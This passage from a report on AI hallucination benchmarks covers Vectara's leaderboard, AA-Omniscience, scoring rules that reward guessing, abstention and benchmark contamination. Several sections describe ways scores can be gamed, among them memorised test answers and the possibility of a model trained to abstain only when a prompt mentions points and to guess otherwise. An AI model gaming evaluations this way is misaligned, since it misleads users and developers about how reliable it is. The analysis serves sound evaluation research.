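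Where a company places a factuality test in its publications is only weak evidence of why it runs the test, since the same company may classify factuality in more than one way. Google DeepMind filed its December 2025 post on the FACTS suite under "Responsibility & Safety". Five months later, Google Research's *A New Era of Innovation* (2026) put factuality under "Improving core capabilities in Gemini", next to efficiency and the handling of many languages. Readers also can't tell from a chapter heading whether a bad score would delay a release.

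The choice of metric affects how a result looks. Claude Mythos 5.1 would look better than Mythos 5 in a table like Google's, which shows only correct answers, but worse by OpenAI's hallucination rate on SimpleQA. Anthropic's net score is almost unchanged between the two models.

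## Independent hallucination leaderboards

Readers can rarely compare figures from two companies' releases because each developer picks its own tests and denominators. Outside leaderboards partly fix this by giving every model the same questions, instructions and grader, but the two best-known leaderboards measure different things. Vectara's tests grounding by checking summaries against their source documents. AA-Omniscience tests factual recall and whether a model abstains when it doesn't know the answer.

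### Vectara's summaries

Vectara sells software that companies use to search their own documents and ask questions about them. It launched its public leaderboard in November 2023 with this procedure:

1. Vectara sent each model 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, and asked for a concise summary that used only facts from the passage.
2. It dropped every document that at least one model had refused to summarise, which left 831.
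3. A trained classifier called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) compared each summary with its document and gave a score from 0 to 1 for how well the document supported it. A summary that scored below 0.5 counted as hallucinated.
4. A model's hallucination rate was the share of its summaries that the classifier flagged.

If an article mentions "the French president" and a summary adds the correct name, the summary is true but contains information that isn't in the article, so a strict checker would flag it.

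GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate in Vectara's first ranking, at 3.0%. Anthropic's Claude 2 had a rate of 8.5%, and Google's PaLM-Chat had the highest, at 27.2%. PaLM-Chat's summaries averaged 221 words and GPT-4's averaged 81, so length probably explains some of the gap. A model that copied sentences from the article would get a perfect score. Vectara accepts this because it set out to test the faithfulness of summaries, not their quality.

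A classifier takes little compute to run and always gives the same verdict on the same summary, but HHEM makes a lot of mistakes. Vectara measured the balanced accuracy of a later open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, at about 77% on one collection of labelled texts and 64% on a set of summaries from another. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported texts that a checker passes and the share of unsupported texts that it catches, so random guessing would score 50%. On FaithBench, a 2024 collection of summaries that automatic checkers had disagreed about, even the best checkers were right only about half the time. Those summaries were unusually hard, and Vectara's leaderboard has since switched to a stronger commercial version of HHEM, so that version's error rate on ordinary summaries should be lower.

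By 2025 several models had hallucination rates below 1%, too low for a classifier with such errors to rank them reliably. The articles were also short and had been public for years. In November 2025 Vectara switched to a new set of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance.

The ranking changed sharply. Several of the strongest reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had hallucination rates above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6%. Smaller and older models did better. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the leaderboard showed 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for a Mistral model and 3.3% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model from the previous year. One plausible explanation is that models that reason at length add inferences and background knowledge that the document doesn't contain. Such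 additions are a real fault in a summary of a contract, but they aren't necessarily false.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells the stronger version of HHEM and tools for correcting hallucinations, so it benefits if customers think hallucination is a serious problem. It has also ranked its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which was near the top of the old list with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. This doesn't show that the rankings are biased, and outsiders can check some of the work with the open classifier.

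Artificial Analysis uses language models instead of a classifier to detect hallucinations in Harvey LAB-AA, its version of a test from the legal AI company Harvey. The model being tested reads the case documents for each of 120 private tasks and drafts legal work such as memos and deposition summaries. One judge model lists statements that contradict the documents or have no basis in them, and a second reviews each item and can dismiss it. A single material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. The check covers only the case documents, so it would not catch an invented precedent, which is the best-known kind of legal hallucination. By June 2026, according to Voss, a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI.

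### How AA-Omniscience works

Models answer the questions in AA-Omniscience without documents or a search tool. Jackson and colleagues released it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. They chose economically important fields where people already use language models. One question asks which Arkansas county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in the 1963 case *Loveless v. Diehl* (the answer is Faulkner County).

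An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions. It took facts from authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, and turned each into a question with a short, exact answer. It then filtered the questions for similarity, difficulty and ambiguity, using results from several developers' models to make sure the set was hard enough.

The agent could also repair a question. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about the output of the Bingham Canyon copper mine for being ambiguous. It also removed one about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation, because the question tested knowledge of a web page rather than Python.

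With this method, Artificial Analysis can add topics and replace old questions much faster than OpenAI could with SimpleQA, which required two people to answer every question. People still review the results, but Jackson and colleagues don't estimate how many reference answers are wrong. They warn that the wording may favour GPT-5 models. Any such advantage was too small to put GPT-5 ahead at launch, when it scored well below zero. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

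AA-Omniscience's grader marks each answer correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The rule for hedged answers is more lenient than SimpleQA's. In one example from the grader's instructions, the model says it doesn't know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as not attempted, so hedging with a wrong name can raise a model's hallucination rate on SimpleQA but not on AA-Omniscience.

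The grader has changed twice. At launch it was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had agreed with human graders more often than the alternatives. Gemini 3 Flash replaced it in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Gemini 3 Flash in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the graders of several tests in the August update and reported that scores rose slightly and overall rankings stayed largely the same.

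### From the launch results to version 1.1

Only three of the 36 models in the first results had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus was highest at 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. In this table, the share of all questions answered wrong and the last three net scores are calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rates that Jackson and colleagues report.

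| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Wrong share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | About 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, yet it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Jackson and colleagues suggest that if such a model reliably identifies questions it can't answer, software can send those questions to a search tool instead.

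The best model also depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Larger open models tended to answer more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

Artificial Analysis published 600 of the 6,000 questions, chosen so that models would score about the same on them as on the full set, and kept the rest private to stop developers from training on them. In October 2026 it replaced the set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 public questions and those that had become too easy, corrected questions that were ambiguous or contained errors, and added new ones. It has also published a sample of version 1.1.

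Most models score lower on version 1.1 because it omits the easy questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell for the same reason when Google removed the easiest questions from SimpleQA. Artificial Analysis shows the old and new net scores side by side and attributes the drop to the new question set.

### Standings in December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 takes the top three places on both net score and accuracy with its three highest reasoning settings, which have net scores of 67, 65 and 64. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4% at its medium setting, just ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. The results for Fable 5.2 are labeled "Default Fallback", which probably means another model answered any question Fable's safeguards blocked.

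This table uses Artificial Analysis's December figures for Fable 5.2 and the figures it published on 28 October for the other models. Values marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Wrong share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | About 12% | About 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | About 4–5% | 11% | 54 |
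| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | About 65% | About 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | About 2% | 4% | 46 |

Out of every 100 questions, Argon answers about 2 incorrectly and fewer than half correctly. Fable 5.2 answers 31 more correctly and about 10 more incorrectly. Fable's net score is much higher, but a hospital that considered one wrong answer worse than four missing answers would prefer Argon.

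The hallucination rates in this table also come from different sets of questions, because each model's rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly. For Fable 5.2 that is 21% of the test, presumably the most obscure part, and for Argon it is 52%. A model that knows more facts is therefore scored on fewer, harder questions.

### What the test is worth in the Intelligence Index

AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Accuracy accounts for 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate accounts for 5%. The net score, the test's headline figure, does not count separately toward the index.

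AA-Omniscience joined the Index in January 2026. From June it counted for 12%, split into 8% and 4%, and it reached its present weight in September. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) also gave more weight to tests with unpublished questions, to prevent gaming. By version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of the Index. AA-Omniscience also makes up 30% of a separate index for finance and accounting, according to Artificial Analysis.

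The hallucination component makes up only 5% of the Index, but the leading models are close enough for it to affect their ranking. On 28 October Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% added about 4.5 points to its score (5% of 89), while Opus 5.5's rate of 50% added 2.5. This two-point difference is larger than Carbon's lead, so Opus 5.5 would almost certainly have stayed first without the hallucination component. Google could advertise the top-ranked model partly because Carbon abstained more.

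The weights give developers a reason to reduce wrong answers. A model with a hallucination rate of 50% would gain 2.5 points if it abstained whenever it would have been wrong, as much as it would gain by raising its accuracy by 25 percentage points. In practice, no model can tell exactly which of its answers are wrong, so it would also abstain on some questions it would have answered correctly.

Learning more facts can lower a model's Index score. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all ones on which it now abstains. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, which adds 0.1 points. But its 12 wrong answers would now be 12 out of 20 non-correct responses instead of 12 out of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, which subtracts about 0.14 points. Its Index score would fall slightly even though it would answer more questions correctly and make no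 new mistakes. This happens only when a model already has high accuracy and a high hallucination rate, and when the new correct answers replace abstentions rather than wrong answers. The net score doesn't have this flaw and would rise from 67 to 68.

### How the press misread Gemini 4 Carbon's 4%

On 13 November, Voss reported in Auton AI News that Gemini 4 Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". The figure is the share of Carbon's non-correct responses that were wrong answers. Voss places Carbon among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so at most 55% of its responses were non-correct, and 4.2% of 55% is 2.3%. Carbon therefore gave at most 23 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, rather than the 42 that most readers would infer from the quote.

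Voss also left out the reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis lists the 4% for Carbon at medium effort. At high effort, the setting that put Carbon first in the Index, its hallucination rate was 11%. It gave wrong answers to about 4% or 5% of all questions at that setting, which is close to Voss's "4.2% of the time" only by coincidence, since Voss's figure is for medium effort.

The same mistake distorts the results much more for models that answer most questions. Someone who read Claude Fable 5.2's rate this way would conclude that it gets 57% of questions wrong, when the true share is about 12%. For Claude Opus 5.5, they would conclude 50%, when the true share is about 17%.

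Voss also compares rates from different tests as if they were on one scale, calling Vectara's 3.3% to 7% the "easy cases" and Carbon's 4.2% the low end for leading models. But Vectara divides by all the summaries it checks, while Artificial Analysis leaves correct answers out of its denominator. Comparing the rates directly would imply that Carbon is more reliable when answering experts' questions from memory than GPT-5.4 is when summarising an article it is given. Voss also reports, from Stanford's AI Index, that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on about 22% of AA-Omniscience questions. If that is the test's published hallucination rate, the share of questions Grok 4.2 got wrong must again be lower.

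Reasoning settings may also explain the conflicting reports of Carbon's launch. Franzen's comparison with Argon matches the high-effort results. Martindale's headline, which ranked Carbon as the least likely to hallucinate, instead fits the medium-effort result now at the top of the list.

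## How scoring rules push models to guess or to decline

AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each wrong answer, partly because of an argument that Kalai and colleagues published in September 2025, two months before the benchmark launched. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

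The first half of the argument is that a model trained only to imitate text will state some falsehoods even if all the text is true. The second half is that later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers judge models mainly by tests on which "I don't know" scores zero, so a model that guesses scores higher.

### Errors from training on text alone

Developers *pretrain* a language model to predict the text in a huge collection, then adjust its behaviour in *post-training*, often to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues first ask what pretraining alone would produce if the collection contained no errors.

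Their proof links writing true statements to a simpler task, sorting true statements from false ones. Imagine a pile in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can sort this pile, because it gives every statement a probability. Let |*E*| be the number of possible errors, and have the model accept a statement if its probability is above 1/|*E*|. A false statement that the model accepts is also one it is fairly likely to write, so a model that sorts badly must write falsehoods too:

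error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. *δ* is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up. Both corrections are usually small. False statements far outnumber valid ones; for example, each person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates. Pretraining keeps *δ* low by pushing the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. If a model misclassified 10% of the pile and each correction were one percentage point, at least 18% of what it wrote would be false.

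Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so nobody can work out one from the others. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that a model's hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

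The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appeared only once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed. If many dates appear only once in a model's training text, many others probably never appear at all, and a model that imitates the text will still supply a date when asked for one of those. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

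Invented references don't fit this pattern. Most publications appear in several places, yet models are known for making up citations. Kalai and colleagues point out that their result sets only a minimum, and suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. A model can also be badly suited to a task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts reliably.

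This applies to a model straight after pretraining. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would imitate human text poorly. In their blog post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

### Why guessing survives further training

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that always guesses will score higher than one that has learned the same facts but abstains when unsure, because some guesses will be right. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

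"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten tests from four well-known leaderboards and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields).

The exception, WildBench, uses real chat requests and scores replies on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets three or four points, while a "fair" reply that contains hallucinations can get five or six. Even there, a model might score higher by making something up than by declining to answer.

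The survey covers a small sample of ten tests, chosen for their influence. HELM, the collection that supplied five of them, contains hundreds of others, and some give credit for expressing uncertainty. One social-bias test asks who probably planted a bomb after a Christian and a Muslim were seen running away, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. But developers put the influential tests in their launch tables, so the survey covers the scores that matter most commercially.

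Awarding no points for an abstention is also reasonable in some fields. When it launched AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that in coding, an attempt that might not work can still be useful. A programmer can test a patch and discard it if it fails, but a reader may never discover that a date is wrong.

Accuracy scoring certainly favours guessing, but how much this has shaped real models is less clear. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. They write that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, but they don't report how often a company rejected a change that reduced hallucination because it lowered accuracy scores. Developers can also resist the incentive. On SimpleQA in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained far more often than GPT-4o, though their developers faced the same leaderboards.

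### When an answer is worth giving

The usual remedy is to take off points for wrong answers, as India's JEE entrance exam does and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues choose a confidence threshold *t* between 0 and 1, then give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer.

Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right. The expected score for answering is

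*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Answering beats abstaining when this expected score is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*. A model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above *t*.

This table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence. A negative number means that the model should abstain.

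| Rule | Cost of a wrong answer | 30% confident | 70% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (*t* = 0) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| AA-Omniscience net score (*t* = 0.5) | 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| *t* = 0.9 | 9 | −6 | −2 | 0.5 |

The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, which is the figure in the *Nature* version.

Jackson and colleagues considered a smaller penalty for AA-Omniscience of half a point per wrong answer. The confidence threshold for answering would then be one third, and a model that answered every question and got half of them right would score 25 instead of 0.

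The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has no fixed threshold, because it uses accuracy and the hallucination rate instead of the net score. With *A* for a model's accuracy and *H* for its hallucination rate, both as fractions, the Index's weights of 10% and 5% imply that answering one more question pays only if

*p* > 1 / (3 − 2*A* − *H*)

The threshold is about 50% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, about 83% for Claude Opus 5.5, and above 100% for Claude Fable 5.2, which is why extra correct answers could lower Fable 5.2's Index score. The more accurate a model is, the more cautious it has to be on the remaining questions, regardless of how much a mistake would harm a user.

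### Low hallucination rates from models that rarely answer

A model that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero under any formula that divides wrong answers by all questions or by all responses that aren't correct. No model in the first AA-Omniscience results came close to declining every question. The most cautious model attempted 42% of them, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

By December 2026, Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a phone, had the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard. The company's launch post, *Introducing LFM3* (2026), gives fuller results on the test's public questions. The shares of wrong answers in this table are calculated from those results.

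| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 7% | About 7% | 7% | 0.5 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B, Liquid AI's previous model | 9% | About 42% | 46% | −33 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, from Alibaba | 16% | About 73% | 86% | −57 |

LFM3 gave a definite answer to about 14% of the questions and got nearly half of those wrong. Someone who saw only its hallucination rate would probably expect its answers to be unusually reliable. Its net score rose by more than 33 points over the previous model's while its accuracy fell slightly, so the entire gain came from giving fewer wrong answers. This is an improvement, but it doesn't mean the model knows more. An even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, earlier had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis.

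Tests with only unanswerable questions have the same weakness. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, asked models about more than 62,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". They built these by recombining parts of real ones and dropped any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They counted every response except an abstention as a hallucination.

Among the six models run on the full set, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1-8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3-12B. But the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. Some of Llama's lead may therefore come from a general tendency to abstain, which can't be detected with a set that has no real concepts.

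In an experiment in the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on GPT-5-mini (GPT-5-thinking-mini in OpenAI's system card), first with no mention of scoring and then with an instruction to make its best guess. Correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. If the answers the model had already been giving stayed the same, the instruction added about 62 answers per 100 questions, 6 right and 56 wrong, which means abstaining had kept one right answer from users for every nine or ten wrong ones.

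Claude Opus 4.5 lost more right answers by abstaining. Its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 37% to 46% with the same instruction, and its scores imply that it had been abstaining on about a third of the questions. On the same assumption, it had withheld one right answer for every two or three wrong ones. Abstaining still gives the better net score at those odds, but a quiz player would want the guesses, as would a researcher who planned to check each answer anyway.

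Abstention can also hide knowledge for reasons unrelated to confidence, as with the refusals that DeepSeek blamed on R1's safety training.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

The right threshold depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone. If a test applies a penalty without stating it, the model has no instruction on how cautious to be, and a developer can fairly complain that the penalty was arbitrary.

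In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the scoring rule in each question, including the points at stake and the confidence level above which the model should answer (75%, for example). The *Nature* version of their paper calls this an *open rubric*, as opposed to a *closed rubric*, which leaves the scoring unstated. They want testers to use open rubrics in the established tests of coding, mathematics and science. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would make little difference while most headline scores still favour guessing.

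To see whether this would change a developer's decision, Kalai and colleagues measured whether a simple method for reducing hallucination raised or lowered scores. A model answers each question twice. If the answers agree, it gives the first one, and if they conflict, it says "I don't know". The researchers tested four models on all of SimpleQA. Each cell shows the score without the method and then with it.

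| Model | Accuracy, closed rubric | Accuracy, open rubric | Net score, closed rubric | Net score, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

Under a closed rubric, the method reduced wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under an open rubric, it raised every score. This supports the claim that accuracy scoring can discourage developers from adopting a fix that works.

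The accuracy columns compare different methods, however. When the rubric was open and had no penalty, the researchers told the models never to abstain and had them pick the better of their two answers, which naturally doesn't lower accuracy. They changed the method because a model can adapt to the scoring only if it is given the scoring rule.

The net scores also show that the two-answer method would have been worthwhile even with an unannounced penalty. Telling the models that they would lose a point for each wrong answer helped even without the method, raising GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Both models can therefore be more careful than they are by default.

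### Objections and replies

A threshold is only useful if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right, and current evidence that models can do this is mixed. The four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose in almost every case. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the two-answer method, so each would have done better by never answering. A model told to answer only when it is 90% sure still answers many questions on which its accuracy is much lower than 90%.

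Kalai and colleagues see this as a reason to use such tests, because they expose overconfidence without asking the model for a percentage. The two-answer method raised scores at these penalties too, so the models had some usable information about their own reliability. Post-training may be part of the problem. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning.

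Users seldom state a penalty for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use in this respect. A developer could train a model to abstain whenever a prompt mentions points and to guess in every other conversation. The model would then do well on open-rubric tests without becoming more reliable when users simply ask a question. Kalai and colleagues' experiment can't rule this out because it measures how models respond to stated rules, not whether training on such rules carries over to ordinary chats.

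People may also prefer a tentative answer to none. If someone asks roughly when a bridge opened, "probably the 1930s, but I'm not certain" is more useful than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues agree that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and abstained is too crude to credit this kind of hedging. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying how much worse a wrong answer is. The *Nature* experiments measured test scores, not how many missing answers users would accept to avoid a false one.

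Kalai and colleagues argue, against those who expect better models or web search to eliminate the problem, that some questions, such as one about an unlisted birthday, have no findable answer. When a search fails, guessing can still raise a model's score if the test doesn't deduct points for errors. Their argument is sound, but the gain shrinks as search improves, because a model that finds 97% of SimpleQA answers online has few questions left to guess on.

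### Which tests now penalise errors

AA-Omniscience is the most prominent test to have adopted a penalty since the 2025 paper. It isn't fully an open rubric, because its prompt encourages abstention but doesn't mention that a wrong answer loses one point. Anthropic now reports the net score in its system cards, and the *Nature* paper cites the Claude Opus 4.6 system card as an example.

The penalty has modest weight in the general ranking. When AA-Omniscience was added to the Intelligence Index, its accuracy and hallucination rate each counted for 6.25% of the index, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Accuracy now counts for twice as much as the hallucination rate. HLE-Diamond, the refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, makes up 10% of the index, and Artificial Analysis still scores it only by the share of correct answers.

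KGHaluBench gives partial credit for abstaining, which has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. Robertson and colleagues cite the 2025 paper as their reason for this rule. They ask a model for three facts about a person or thing. The model earns one point for each correct fact, one point for abstaining, and none if it describes the wrong person or thing. It therefore gains by answering only if it expects to get more than one fact right.

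The harshest rule is in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the test of legal drafting. The benchmark gives a zero score for a *material* hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Artificial Analysis added the rule in version 1.1 after Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations were a main factor in which drafts lawyers preferred. The original version gave credit for each task on which a model's work met every criterion on a checklist, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores from the two versions.

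| Model, at its highest setting | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model in the top 15 but ranked tenth. Without the hallucination check, it would probably have ranked much higher.

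Yet this rule doesn't reward a model for admitting uncertainty about something the checklist requires. Suppose a model can't determine which of two conflicting clauses governs a contract. If it leaves the point open, it misses a criterion and scores zero for the task. Picking the wrong clause also scores zero, so the model loses nothing by guessing. The rule mainly discourages unsupported claims about points outside the checklist. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "near-pass" rate, which credits work that misses one or two criteria if it contains no material hallucination. On that measure, a model can leave one point open and still get credit, but it could lose all credit for the task by inventing an answer.

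## Other ways a score can improve while accuracy does not

A factuality score can also rise for reasons other than guessing, abstaining or knowing more. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that pursuing a measure can break its link with the goal. In the *regressional* form, picking the highest of several noisy scores also selects for luck. In the *extremal* form, a link that held for ordinary scores fails for extreme ones. For example, SimpleQA may rank models well when they score around 50%, but when they score around 97%, errors in its answer key could decide the order. In the *causal* form, someone changes the score without changing what it stood for, as a teacher does by altering pupils' grades. In the *adversarial* form, people with other goals exploit the measure. The usual example is a possibly untrue story from colonial India,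 in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

### Test questions in the training data

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model that has memorised the SimpleQA question about *To Serve and Protect* and its answer from its training data will correctly name KVOS-TV. But testers use SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to estimate how accurately a model can answer questions about millions of obscure facts, and memorising the test answers barely improves its accuracy on the rest. If a model that would otherwise get 40% of the questions right memorises the answers to a random quarter of them, its score rises to 55%.

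Test questions end up on the web in several ways. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a system for finding exact strings in huge collections of text, found tests whose makers had taken questions from the web, quizzes that had borrowed from a test, and blogs and papers that printed questions as examples. SimpleQA is exposed in at least the last way, because Haas and colleagues print several of its questions with their answers, including where the biologist David Hibbett got his undergraduate degree (the University of Massachusetts Amherst).

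A benchmark's exposure doesn't prove that a model trained on its answers. Haas and colleagues worry that some gains on SimpleQA come from overfitting to its quirks, but they didn't test for contamination. Alibaba's reported 42-point jump for Qwen3 is suspicious, but contamination is unproven there too. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites earlier evidence of contamination for TruthfulQA, which has been public since 2021.

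Outsiders can't search the training data of closed models, so they use indirect checks:

- They can look for the test online. *BenchMarker* (2026) searches the web for each question with its answer and has a language model judge whether the same item appears in the results. Pages that contain only the underlying fact don't count.
- They can cut a question short. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), researchers gave models, for example, the first 60% of a problem and checked whether they could supply the rest and the answer.
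- They can reword the questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), changes of wording on a public knowledge test cut accuracy by 19.8 points in law and ethics but only 2.1 points in history. The researchers had also found more of the questions online in the fields with large drops.
- They can compare questions about events before and after the model's training data ends. Zhang, Dev and colleagues, in *Test of Time*, found this unreliable. Questions written by a language model and fill-in-the-blank questions from the same material showed very different patterns over time.

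Each check can mislead. A model may do worse on a reworded question because the new wording is harder, and a question that is online may not be in the training data. Even when researchers can search that data, exact matching misses paraphrased copies. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own counts.

### What the public and private questions show

A cleaner check is to compare scores on public questions with scores on private questions of the same kind. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models when it launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. Net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and scores on the public questions were on average 0.2 points lower.

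If contamination had given most models a large advantage on the public questions, their public scores would have been higher. The result rules that out for October 2026. It also means a developer who runs only the public questions should get close to the full result.

But the comparison probably came too early to test for contamination. Artificial Analysis had just dropped the 600 questions that had been public since November 2025, so the new public sample presumably appeared with version 1.1, and the 86 models had little or no chance of being trained on it. The result mainly shows that the two groups of questions are equally hard, which makes it a good baseline. If models released in 2027 do clearly better on the public questions, contamination will be the most likely explanation.

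One contaminated model could also easily go unnoticed in this result. If the 86 net scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, a correlation of 0.991 would be compatible with typical gaps of about 4 points between a model's public score and the score predicted from its private one.

The comparison also would not detect anything that raised both scores. A developer could write practice questions from the same official documents, which would teach the model some real facts but prepare it unusually well for this test. Private questions can also leak, because testers usually have to send them to the developer's servers. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its private questions on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

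SimpleQA has no private questions to compare with, but someone could write new ones using OpenAI's original method and test whether models do worse on them. Zhang and colleagues' result is a reason to keep the method the same, because questions written differently could produce a gap in scores even without contamination.

### True answers that look different from false ones

OpenAI used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA for GPT-4's score of about 60%. Many of the wrong options in this version paraphrase one another. Suppose three options say in different words that a song is about drugs, and a fourth says it is about growing up. Only one option can be right, so a model can rule out the three that agree and choose the fourth without knowing the song.

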